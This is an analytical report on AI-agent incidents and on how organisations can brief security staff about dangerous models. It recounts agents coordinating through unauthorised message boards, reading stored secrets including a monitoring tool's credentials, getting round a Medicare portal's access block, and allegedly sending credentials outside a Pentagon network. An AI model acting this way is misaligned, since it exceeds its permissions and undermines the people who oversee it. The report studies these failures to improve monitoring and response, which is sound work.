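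METR's evidence about the staff is thinner. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to create unauthorised boards since at least May. They said this in late July and August, when OpenAI was already studying what had happened, so it does not prove that they knew in May. METR did not try to settle who knew what. It and OpenAI had agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions, mostly about the models and their behaviour, which excluded OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says that the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

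### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it mostly applied them to staff's use of models for coding, not to research tests. It has since extended them to the training and testing of its frontier models, and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools.

The most serious alerts now page someone at any hour, and the people paged are allowed to end the experiment. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

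A faster response would also have helped on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which staff had seen in both May and June. The company will specify which teams take part in a response and who may pause or end a test. It was still developing some of the tools in August, including one that would end a test if nobody answered the page. In the published plan, OpenAI doesn't say whether on-call staff will learn what a model can do before its tests begin.

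### Whether secrecy was to blame

There is some reason to suspect secrecy, because only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the internal research model that did most of the damage, and the company had used tenting on earlier projects such as o1. A responder who had never heard of the research model would have had trouble judging how dangerous its behaviour was.

But OpenAI doesn't say that an access restriction kept the warning from anyone. The responders of 27 June traced the alert to a particular test and discovered how the agents were communicating. OpenAI doesn't describe anyone being refused information they asked for, or withholding it because a rule required it. It says that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising such behaviour can take several specialist teams. Its remedies are mostly rules about what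 to pass on, to whom and how fast, and it would presumably have changed its access lists if it had thought they were at fault.

The best explanation is therefore that staff failed to escalate what they knew and that there was too little monitoring. The evidence does not establish that the incident was a failure of compartmentalisation.

The failure to escalate seems to have mattered more than the gap in monitoring. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That warning would have been valuable, but an internal team had seen the board about 46 days before the breach, and on-call staff had known about it for two weeks.

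This conclusion depends heavily on a company's report about itself. Outside lawyers took part in the response, and Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena two days before the report came out. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents, so it may yet find that secrecy played some part. The notes from 27 June and a list of who could open them would help settle the question.

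### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began before the Hugging Face break-in and came to light because of it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI discovered the case during a wider review of misbehaving models, which it started after July. An agent researching public spending on medicine had gone into a portal that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a way around the block.

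The harm was small. The agent obtained aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The timing is of more interest here, and documents that a minister released to parliament in November show much of it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order, in Australian time:

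- On 19 June the agent broke in. It was still 18 June in the United States, which is why some accounts give that date.
- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally.
- At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- On the afternoon of 11 September the agency's security team found the email in a daily check of that inbox.
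- On 15 September the team confirmed that the portal had a security flaw.

The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after OpenAI's email.

The reason the agency didn't know changed over time. For about the first eight weeks, nobody seems to have known. OpenAI wasn't examining these runs closely enough to notice, and the government's systems didn't detect the agent either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why those systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

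OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August at the latest, and Services Australia did not learn of it until 29 days after that date. This is the clearest example in these incidents of one party holding a fact that another needed, though the reason for the delay is less clear. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026). His remark suggests that OpenAI waited until it knew more. That would be a decision to withhold the information for a time, but it wouldn't show that the company meant to hide the breach permanently. The report may also have sat in a queue of similar findings, since the review covered billions of runs.

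Whatever the reason for the delay, for four weeks a company on another continent knew about the flaw in the portal and Services Australia did not. The agency therefore couldn't fix it, and the flaw was still there in mid-September. Somebody else could have used it in that time, although no evidence has emerged that anyone did.

After 10 September, the failure was in how the email was handled. The agency's security operations centre works round the clock, but the email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and it waited there for almost 36 hours. A phone call from OpenAI to the centre would probably have reached an analyst within minutes. Kwon told the hearing that the company would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

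### An alleged agent on a Pentagon network

The third case is much less certain. WIRED reported it on 29 October 2026, citing unnamed sources, and The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) summarises the allegations. A contractor working for Accenture reportedly connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to a Defense Department system that several intelligence agencies use. The contractor reportedly gave the agent their own login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. It is said to have run there for about two months before anyone identified it.

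The system was on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, and held sensitive but unclassified material. WIRED's sources said the agent appears to have sent the contractor's passwords and a map of the network to an outside website with a known security weakness. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* presents the credential leak as confirmed, which goes further than WIRED's wording as others report it. Nobody has shown that an attacker used the material or that anyone reached a classified network.

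Accenture denies wrongdoing and told WIRED that the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) points out that the company did not name the investigators. Accenture also did not make clear whether it was denying that the agent had been connected and had sent data out, or only that it had broken any obligation. The Pentagon declined to comment on its systems. Because the sources are anonymous and the denial is broad, outsiders can't tell how much of the story is true.

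If the sources are right, the network's defenders went two months without knowing that the agent existed. Nobody had classified that fact or put it in a compartment. The agent worked under the contractor's login, so an analyst reviewing the records would have seen a busy programmer with administrator rights. She would have needed some way to tell an AI agent's activity from a person's. A list of approved agents would not have been enough, because nobody had approved this one. (The Pentagon had already barred its staff from using Claude.)

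The sources also allege that Accenture's employees did not treat the discovery as urgent and that the company did not at first report it to the government. This could have been poor escalation, if the employees thought the matter trivial, or withholding, if they understood it and kept quiet. Matt Triner, who runs an IT consultancy in Washington, told WIRED that contractors can fear losing contracts if they disclose a breach. That motive is plausible in general, but his comment is not evidence that it applied to Accenture. The public record doesn't show whether anyone had a legal duty to report the discovery.

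### How a reviewer can tell the difference

After an incident, a reviewer will hear "we weren't told" from almost everyone. The reviewer can start by finding out when a person first understood the fact in question, which may be long after a computer recorded it. The Medicare breach left traces in OpenAI's records in June, but the company seems not to have known about it until its review. The reviewer can then check who could open the relevant file on the date a person first understood the fact, and whether anyone decided to keep the file from someone else.

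| Reason | Signs in the records | What staff tend to say | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | A refused request, an access list that omits a role, an instruction not to discuss the matter, a finished warning waiting for approval | "I wasn't allowed to tell them" | OpenAI's 29 days of silence towards Services Australia, if it chose to wait |
| Not escalated | A ticket, chat or email that describes the problem, which the right person could have opened but never received or never acted on | "I thought it was part of the test" or "I assumed they knew" | The message board at OpenAI in May and June |
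| Not monitored | No human record from the time; the facts appear only when someone searches old logs, or no logs exist | "We had no idea" | The Medicare breach before OpenAI's review; the Pentagon agent, if the allegations are true |

The dates of permissions matter because organisations often widen access during an emergency. A responder who can read everything about a model in August may have had no access in June. A finished but unsent warning is a better sign of withholding than a long silence. If someone had held back a notice to Services Australia that OpenAI's security team drafted in mid-August, the draft and its comments would show that. If no draft existed until September, neglect would be more likely.

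When monitoring was missing, the reviewer should also ask why. Sometimes the reason is cost or an oversight. But if a restricted project kept its logs from the security team, the team's ignorance results from secrecy, even though the records look the same as they would after neglect. To tell the two apart, the reviewer should ask who decided where the logs would go and whether the monitoring team knew the project existed.

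Secrecy can also cause escalation to fail. Staff who work among compartments learn not to ask about other people's projects or talk about their own. They may never make a request that someone could refuse, so a record with no refusals is only weak evidence that secrecy played no part. One check is to see whether similar alerts reached the leaders faster from projects that anyone in the company could discuss. Another is to ask the on-call staff, separately and without their managers, whom they believed they were allowed to tell.

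## Telling security staff the danger without telling them the secret

An organisation can warn its security staff about a dangerous AI system without telling them everything about it. It can give them a hazard briefing, which covers what the system might do to the people and machines around it and how to respond, but not how it was built or what it is for. Chemical companies and intelligence agencies have used similar arrangements for years, and their rules already address several problems that will arise in briefing guards on an AI model.

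### Secret chemicals in the workplace

Suppose a factory uses a solvent whose ingredients its competitors want to know. The workers need to know that it burns easily and damages the liver, but they usually don't need to know its name. US law covers such cases in paragraph (i) of 29 CFR 1910.1200, the hazard communication standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. Interactive Learning Paradigms, Incorporated, a private company, reproduces the current text.

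Each hazardous chemical must have a safety data sheet with 16 standard headings, and workers must be able to read it on every shift. The manufacturer may leave out the chemical's identity and exact concentration if it can support its claim that they are trade secrets. It must then state on the sheet that it has withheld this information, and it must still describe the chemical's properties and effects. If it finds no information for a heading, it must mark that too, so that readers don't take missing data to mean the chemical is harmless.

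Similarly, under the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Trade Secret Hazardous Chemical* (2011), a mine operator must identify a secret chemical in a way that people can use but that doesn't reveal the secret. An AI system with a secret name also needs a name that security staff can use, because an analyst can't easily report trouble with a system she has no name for.

The 2024 revision made firms disclose more about concentrations, as the side-by-side comparison in Oregon OSHA's *1910.1200 Hazard Communication* (2024) shows. Firms could previously withhold a percentage altogether, but now they must give the narrowest of 13 bands that fits, such as 10% to 30%. Makers of mixtures have until November 2027 to comply. OSHA's *Department of Labor announces final rule updating the Hazard Communication Standard* (2024) presented such changes as a way to ensure that trade secrets don't prevent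 workers and first responders from getting critical hazard information. Bands would also suit AI test results. An analyst who reads that a model can reach another machine in "one to ten minutes" knows how fast she must act, and a rival learns less from the band than from the exact figure.

In a medical emergency, the firm must immediately tell the treating doctor or nurse what the chemical is if the treatment depends on it. It can ask for a confidentiality agreement later. The doctor or nurse, not the firm, decides whether there is an emergency, according to NOAA's *Chemical Hazard Communication Summary*, a training page from the US ocean and weather agency.

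At other times, health professionals and employees must ask in writing, explain why knowing the properties and precautions isn't enough, and promise confidentiality. If the firm refuses, it must give its reasons within 30 days and explain how other information could meet the need. The person who asked can take the refusal to OSHA. But the paragraph never requires a firm to reveal its secret process for making the chemical. An AI company could similarly tell security staff about its model's hazards while keeping its training recipe secret.

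The standard also requires training when a worker starts a job and whenever a new hazard arrives. The training must cover how to detect a release, for instance by smell. Updating is the weak point for anyone copying the standard, because a firm has three months to add significant new information to a data sheet. That delay may be tolerable for a solvent, which doesn't gain new properties, but a company can replace an AI model in an afternoon.

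### Tear lines

An intelligence report may contain both a warning that local police could use and details that would expose the source. The agency can write the warning separately, below a "tear line", so that people can share it without the rest. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets out the rules. A July 2026 copy of the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists that version.

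A tear line gives the substance of a report without sources, methods or operational details, and at a lower classification when possible. Its facts and judgements must be consistent with the original, so an agency can't use it to give a reassuring cover story. Someone who needs a tear line may propose the wording, but the agency that wrote the report must approve it. That agency generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours if the threat is imminent. It must justify a refusal, and the requester can appeal to the head of the agency.

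When an agency uses a tear line to report an unevaluated threat against a particular target in the United States, it must label the source "potentially credible" or "undetermined". Agencies must also tell recipients if they later change their assessment of a source.

The analyst from the earlier sections can't count on any of this. Agencies may leave sensitive compartmented information out of a tear line, so the facts in her test report's annex might never appear in one. The directive covers intelligence reports, and a test report on a model may not count as one. Her agency could still copy the deadlines, the right of appeal and the labels.

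### Writing a hazard briefing

Only someone who is read in can write the briefing, and the work goes in seven steps:

1. List the decisions that each role may have to make quickly.
2. Find the facts about the model that each decision depends on.
3. Remove the technique and the mission.
4. Get the secret's owner and a safety officer to approve the text.
5. Brief people, before the model goes live.
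6. Drill them.
7. Revise the briefing whenever the model, its permissions or its machines change.

The role-by-role table in the section on present rules is a starting point for the first two steps. The writer also has to talk to the local administrators, because a test report won't include local problems such as a password left on a nearby server.

To illustrate the third step, suppose the report on an invented model contains this sentence: "While sorting satellite images for Northern Command, the model, trained with method M, found an administrator's password in 9 of 40 trials and logged in to a second server after a median of four minutes." The analyst needs to know that the model can use passwords it finds and reach a second machine in one to ten minutes. She doesn't need to know about the satellite images, Northern Command, the training method or the exact figures.

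The owner and the safety officer both approve the text because the owner, who will answer for a leak, is likely to cut too much, and the safety officer, who will answer for a missed incident, is likely to add too much. The safety officer should be read in but shouldn't report to the head of the project. If the two can't agree, a named superior should decide within the tear-line deadlines. In government, someone with authority over the classification guide must also agree to the briefing's marking. Some guards have no clearance, so their version may have to be unclassified.

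The safety officer could run the drill by replaying records of the model's behaviour in tests, mixed with records of ordinary faults, and seeing which ones the analysts act on. The safest rule for the last step is that no new version goes live until both approvers have signed a revised briefing or confirmed the old one.

### Two drafts

The first draft is for a guard. The system, room and telephone numbers are invented.

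> This hazard briefing for guards in Building 4 covers System 12, version 3, and is valid until 1 June or until the version changes. Room 110 contains computers that run System 12, an AI system. There is no radiation and there are no dangerous chemicals. If there is a fire, follow the normal fire plan and let the crew in. System 12 can write emails and chat messages that look as if a member of staff sent them. We have seen this in tests but not in this building. The system has no connection to the telephones or the door locks. Don't admit a visitor, release equipment or let anyone reconnect a cable because a message tells you to, however urgent it is and whoever seems to have sent it. Ring that person on the number printed on your card. If you can't reach them, ring the duty officer on 4400. The red switch outside Room 110 cuts the system's network connection. It doesn't cut the power or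 delete anything. Press it if a network analyst or the duty officer asks you to, in person or by telephone, or if you find someone without an escort working on the machines. Then ring 4400. You don't need anyone else's permission, and nobody will discipline you for pressing it in good faith. We have left out what the system is for and how it works. Don't discuss this page outside the building. If any of it is unclear, ring 4400.

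The second is for the analyst who watches the network.

> This hazard briefing for network analysts covers System 12, version 3, which runs on machines A1 to A8 and has account names beginning with "s12". It is valid until 1 June or until the version changes. Tests showed that the system can find unknown flaws in common server software, write working attacks and use passwords it comes across. It can get from a first probe to a login on another machine in one to ten minutes. We suspect that it may leave files on shared servers for other copies of itself to use. We haven't tested whether it can alter the logs on its own machines, so check them against the records from the network equipment. In normal use, A1 to A8 connect only to D1 and D2. Treat any other connection from them, or an s12 login anywhere else, as an intrusion. Cut the link before you investigate, either with the "isolate 12"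 command or by asking the guard to press the red switch. You may do this on your own authority. Then ring 4400, save the logs and leave the machines running. Don't discuss the response by email or chat, because the system may be able to read it. If someone tells you that the traffic is part of a test, check the test list printed for your shift. If the test isn't listed, or the traffic goes beyond the machines listed for it, cut the link anyway. Only the system's owner and the safety officer, acting together, may reconnect it. We have left out the system's purpose, its design and its full test results.

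The guard's page leaves out the model's skill at breaking into computers because none of his decisions depend on it. The analyst's page uses the labels D1 and D2 because a name like "the satellite-image store" would have given away the mission. The paragraph about tests responds to an incident at OpenAI on 27 June, when on-call staff traced an alert to a known test and let the run continue.

### What the choices cost, in a made-up example

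There seems to be no published trial of hazard briefings for AI systems, so the numbers in this example are invented. They show which assumptions matter but don't estimate the risk at any real site.

Suppose 40 people have been told the full secret about an AI model and 60 security staff have not. Each informed person has a 0.001 chance of leaking what they know in a given year. A leak of the full secret does 100 units of harm, a leak of the hazard information does 10, and a missed incident does 50. The chance of an incident is 0.2 a year. Each informed person nearby has a 0.05 chance of noticing it, and anyone who notices it can stop it. At any time, 4 of the people who know the full secret and 16 of the security staff are nearby.

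If each of 40 people independently has a 0.001 chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1−0.999^40, or about 3.9%. If a leak causes a loss of 100, the expected loss from leaks is 3.9 a year. If each of the four informed people nearby independently has a 0.95 chance of missing an incident, the chance that all four miss it is 0.95^4, or about 81%. The expected loss from missed incidents is then 0.2 × 0.81 × 50, or about 8.1 a year.

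| Expected yearly loss | Staff uninformed | Everyone read in | Hazard briefings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks of the full secret | 3.9 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Leaks of hazard information | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Missed incidents | 8.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Total (before rounding the parts) | 12.1 | 13.1 | 8.1 |

Telling all security staff the secret is the worst choice here. It would be worse than hazard briefings even if it made staff certain to notice every incident, because the loss from leaks alone is 9.5. Briefings cut the loss from missed incidents by more than half and add only 0.6 in losses from leaks.

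The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows where briefings become no better than leaving the staff uninformed.

| Assumption | In the example | Briefings stop paying at about |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a hazard leak | 10 | 78 |
| Yearly chance that a briefed person leaks | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Yearly chance of an incident | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Chance that a newly briefed person notices | 0.05 | 0.005 |
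| Extra false alarms a year, costing 1 each | 0 | 4 |

The third row is probably the most open to dispute. Given these numbers, someone who expects one incident every 50 years should reject the briefings, and nobody has a long enough record to prove that estimate wrong.

The formula also assumes that people act independently, which they don't. A thief could copy the briefing from a shared drive without any of the 60 people leaking anything. This sort of theft would raise the chance of a hazard leak above the formula's estimate of about 6% a year, but the total would have to reach about 46% before the risks of the briefings outweighed their benefits.

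Independence is a less plausible assumption for noticing incidents, since analysts in the same room look at the same screens and tend to believe the same explanation. We can allow for this by supposing that some incidents leave no sign that any of them could see. Briefings are still worthwhile unless about 87% of incidents are like this. Equivalently, the 16 newly briefed people need only notice as much as two independent observers would. The case for briefings therefore doesn't depend much on independence, although the size of the benefit does.

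### How often people leak

The result in the example depends heavily on the leak probability of 0.001. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist Grimes (2016) tried to estimate this number from real cases to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed.

His model treats the same formula, 1−(1−p)^N, as the average number of leaks a year from N people, and assumes leaks arrive at random at that rate. The chance that the secret is out after t years is then 1−e^(−t(1−(1−p)^N)). For 40 people over one year this gives 3.8% instead of 3.9%, so the choice of model hardly affects the example. It matters for very large groups, because the rate can never go above one leak a year. Even an infinite number of conspirators would have a 37% chance of keeping the secret for a year, which can't be right.

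Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out. His estimates run from 0.00000409 to 0.000245 per person per year. The example's 0.001 is about four times his highest estimate and about 240 times his lowest.

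With his figures, the ranking in the example changes:

| Yearly chance that a person leaks | Staff uninformed | Everyone read in | Hazard briefings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (the example) | 12.1 | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.000245 (Grimes's highest) | 9.1 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.00000409 (Grimes's lowest) | 8.2 | 3.63 | 3.60 |

Leaving staff uninformed is now the worst choice in both of his rows. At his lowest figure for leaks, a briefing and full access are almost equally good. At his highest, full access for everyone would be the best choice if understanding the whole system raised each security worker's chance of noticing an incident from 5% to about 8%. Feynman would have readily believed that. So anyone who wants to keep security staff out of a compartment is relying on a fairly high estimate of how often people leak.

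Grimes's figures may be too low for this purpose. To be generous to the conspirators, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's employees as knowing about PRISM. If about 120 had known, the same calculation would give 0.001. His cases also end in public exposure, so they may miss spies who quietly pass secrets to a foreign government. But he used only secrets that came out. He accepts that this could push his estimates up, though he thinks his other assumptions more than make up for it.

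He concludes that secrets probably survive more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet. With his lowest figure, 2,531 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. With the example's 0.001, only 10 could. This is a good reason to limit the full secret to a small group, but a weaker reason to limit hazard information, because its exposure does less harm.

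*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the published model's equations for groups whose size changes and left the results for constant groups as they were. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) extends the model to groups that grow. A briefed group grows because guards who leave still remember what they read. If 12 of the 60 left each year and the site replaced them, about 120 people would know the hazard information after five years. In the example, that would raise the yearly harm from hazard leaks from 0.6 to 1.1.

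### What can go wrong with a briefing

Describing a hazard can reveal the secret. From the line about unknown flaws in server software, a foreign intelligence service would learn that the site has a model with that skill, which it might not have known. In the example, briefings are still worthwhile if the chance that a hazard leak exposes everything is below about 76%. But sometimes the model's ability is the secret, as it seems to have been with OpenAI's o1. The harm from a hazard leak is then close to 100, which is too high for briefings to be worthwhile.

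In that case the organisation could read in one analyst per shift. Five extra people would be enough to have one on duty at all times. In the example, this is worthwhile if that analyst has about a 6% chance of noticing an incident, compared with 5% for everyone else. Someone whose job is to watch the network should manage that. The other analysts could get the instructions without the reasons ("treat any other connection as an intrusion and cut the link"). The read-in analyst would have to keep checking that those rules still fit the model.

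A briefing may also frighten people. A guard who hears that a dangerous AI is behind the door could press the switch whenever the lights flicker, and four extra false alarms a year would cancel the benefit in the example. That is why the guard's page describes what the system can't do, and the analyst's page describes normal traffic.

A briefing may instead tempt staff to leak, since a criminal might pay to know that a model can break into computers. In the example, briefed staff would have to become ten times as likely to leak before the briefings did more harm than good. The pages also contain no login to the model or instructions for using it. The tempting part of the analyst's page is the network layout, which she already knows.

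I worry more about vagueness, because two cautious approvers will tend to produce it. Neither would object to "Be vigilant around System 12", which reveals nothing, but staff will forget it within a week. The tear-line directive sets a useful standard in its rules for public terrorism alerts. The threat information behind an "imminent" alert must be specific enough to support recommending protective measures. A writer can apply this standard to each line of a hazard briefing and cut any sentence that wouldn't change what a guard or an analyst does.

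### Who may stop the system

A briefing does little good if the analyst then has to find someone with permission to act. The example assumes that anyone who notices an incident can stop it. If staff could stop only half the incidents they noticed, the yearly advantage of briefings over silence would shrink from 4.0 to 1.7.

People who are not read in should therefore be able to stop the system, just as a nurse can decide that a patient's condition is an emergency. For System 12, any analyst, incident responder or guard on duty can cut the network connection, but restoring it takes two read-in people. Restarting has the stricter rule because a mistaken restart could let an intrusion continue, while a mistaken stop usually loses a few hours of work.

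This is harder when soldiers or pilots depend on the model's output, because cutting the model off could put them in danger. The owner should decide in advance which connections have to survive. The analyst might keep A1 to A8 linked to D1 and D2 and cut everything else. Alternatively, a read-in duty officer could have a fixed time to overrule her, and the stop would go ahead if he didn't answer. The time limit has to suit the model. OpenAI's 30 minutes would be far too long for System 12, which can reach another machine in as little as one minute.

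Someone should also tell the analyst afterwards whether she judged the alert correctly, even if the reason is secret. Otherwise she can't get better at judging alerts.

### Checks for an auditor

An auditor who is not read in can still find out a good deal:

- Visit a night shift unannounced and ask a guard and an analyst what they would do if the system misbehaved. Compare their answers with their briefings.
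- Have an administrator show which version is running and on which machines, and compare that with the briefing.
- Ask which roles may order a stop without being read in, and check that someone in such a role is on duty at every hour. Then run a drill and time it from the alert to the cut connection. The site fails if anyone waited for approval from a person who is read in.
- Read the records of past stops and find out what happened to the people who ordered them.
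- Look for briefings that are still waiting for approval, and see how long they have waited.

Two further checks need an auditor with full access. First, the auditor goes through the test report and lists every hazard that never reached a briefing. Second, the auditor gives all the briefings for a system to an expert who knows nothing about that system, and who has the right clearance if the briefings are classified, and asks what the expert can work out. The guard's page and the analyst's page may each be harmless alone, but a thief who stole both could combine them. If the expert can name the mission or the training method, the owner and the safety officer need to rewrite the briefings.

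## What developers and government customers cannot tell each other

The person who writes a hazard briefing has to read the model's test report and talk to the people who run the machines. When a government buys a model from a company, there may be nobody who can do both. The company's researchers know how they trained the model and where it has misbehaved, but they may not see what a classified customer does with it, and the customer may never hear about faults the company found in its tests.

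Suppose a model begins to use passwords it finds, but only after six hours of continuous work. The developer saw this twice in testing and thought it too rare to mention. On the customer's classified network, tasks run for days and the fault appears every week. The developer doesn't know that anyone runs the model for so long, so it hasn't told the customer that the running time matters.

The company withholds what it knows from the customer only out of commercial caution and could choose to share it at any time, whereas the customer's staff could go to prison for telling the company too much.

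### How nuclear experts test a commercial model

Nuclear weapons are probably the hardest subject for a company to test alone. An employee can't check a model's description of a bomb without knowing the correct one, which is secret by law. OpenAI acknowledged in safety reports around the start of 2025 that it could not fully assess some of the steps in building a weapon because it had no access to classified nuclear information.

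In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's Claude in a secure environment. The agency's experts could judge whether the model's answers would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on its Claude 4 models said the agency gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic did not publish the results.

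An uncleared researcher at Anthropic could therefore learn that something in the model worried the government, but presumably not which answer. That makes the problem hard to fix. Training the model to refuse every question about nuclear physics would also stop it from helping students and reactor engineers with the subject.

After about a year of testing, the agency wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy, at a level that Anthropic's technical staff could read. They used it to build a classifier, a separate program that flags worrying conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a trial on hundreds of invented prompts, the classifier caught about 95% of the questions about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones.

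The classifier's results were messier on real conversations. It flagged some harmless ones when news from the Middle East had people asking about nuclear weapons. It also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending harmful prompts as a routine check and didn't know the classifier was running.

The list of signs works much like a tear line, since it gives the company something to act on but withholds the physics. Anthropic cannot check, though, whether the list covers everything that worries the agency. The list also describes dangerous users, so it would not help with a model that misuses passwords on a government network. The people who run the network are best placed to list the signs of that.

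### The US and UK testing institutes

Other government testing has been more open. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute both look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and report what they find to the developer. In 2025 the US center found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI also showed the British institute non-public details of how its safeguards against biological misuse worked, and the institute sent back more than a dozen reports on them. None of this testing involved a customer's mission, so the reports contained no mission details that had to be removed.

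By May 2026 the US center had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was also considering whether to require the Pentagon to test the safety of models for federal, state and local governments.

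Since then, the center has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has stopped publishing its research, and it has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials will move there. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear the center will soften its findings to suit the industry, while others hope the move will bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

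The analyst on a classified network immediately loses the published reports, which she had been able to read without a clearance or anyone's permission. The center may still send its findings to developers and other agencies, but she now depends on someone to forward them.

### Claude and the capture of Maduro

In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The next month, news outlets reported that the military had used Claude in the operation. Claude's role in it is not public.

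According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in a sensitive overseas operation, and defence officials then questioned whether they could depend on Claude during military operations. Press reports that Anthropic itself put into the court record identified the operation as Maduro's capture.

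Anthropic cited newspapers to show where its product had been used. This may mean that the company knew little about what its customer was doing, or that a cleared employee knew but was forbidden to say. In February the company said it could not comment on whether Claude had been used in any particular operation. In March it told the California court that it could not see what military users typed into Claude and could not switch the model off remotely. If that is right, Anthropic could write rules for the Pentagon but had little way of finding out whether the Pentagon followed them.

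The Pentagon also had incomplete information. It knew what it asked Claude to do, but it couldn't inspect the model to find out which requests Claude would refuse, or whether the next version would refuse more. The Justice Department argued that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the Pentagon uncertain about how it could use Claude and risk disabling military systems during operations, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two appeals judges suggested at a hearing in May that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic were reason enough to exclude the company.

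Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted a promise about what it could not see. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but wanted the contract to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful purposes". Its spokesman said in February that it had no interest in either use Anthropic feared, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. MeriTalk reports that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the military needs "full access" to any model in its sensitive systems and that operational control does not belong to a technology company.

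The Pentagon has a point, because a commander can't stop during an operation to ask a supplier whether the model will keep working. Anthropic's reply is also reasonable. The company stated its restrictions openly, and a customer who disliked them could buy from someone else.

### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 3 March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally found that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, and the courts have disagreed.

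On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation. The law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the court found that Anthropic's good-faith enforcement of its contract terms was neither. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim".

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. This second law also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training a model to refuse tasks counts, however good the motive. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude to stop it doing authorised national-security work. In dissent,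 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". (The quotation comes from a news report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.)

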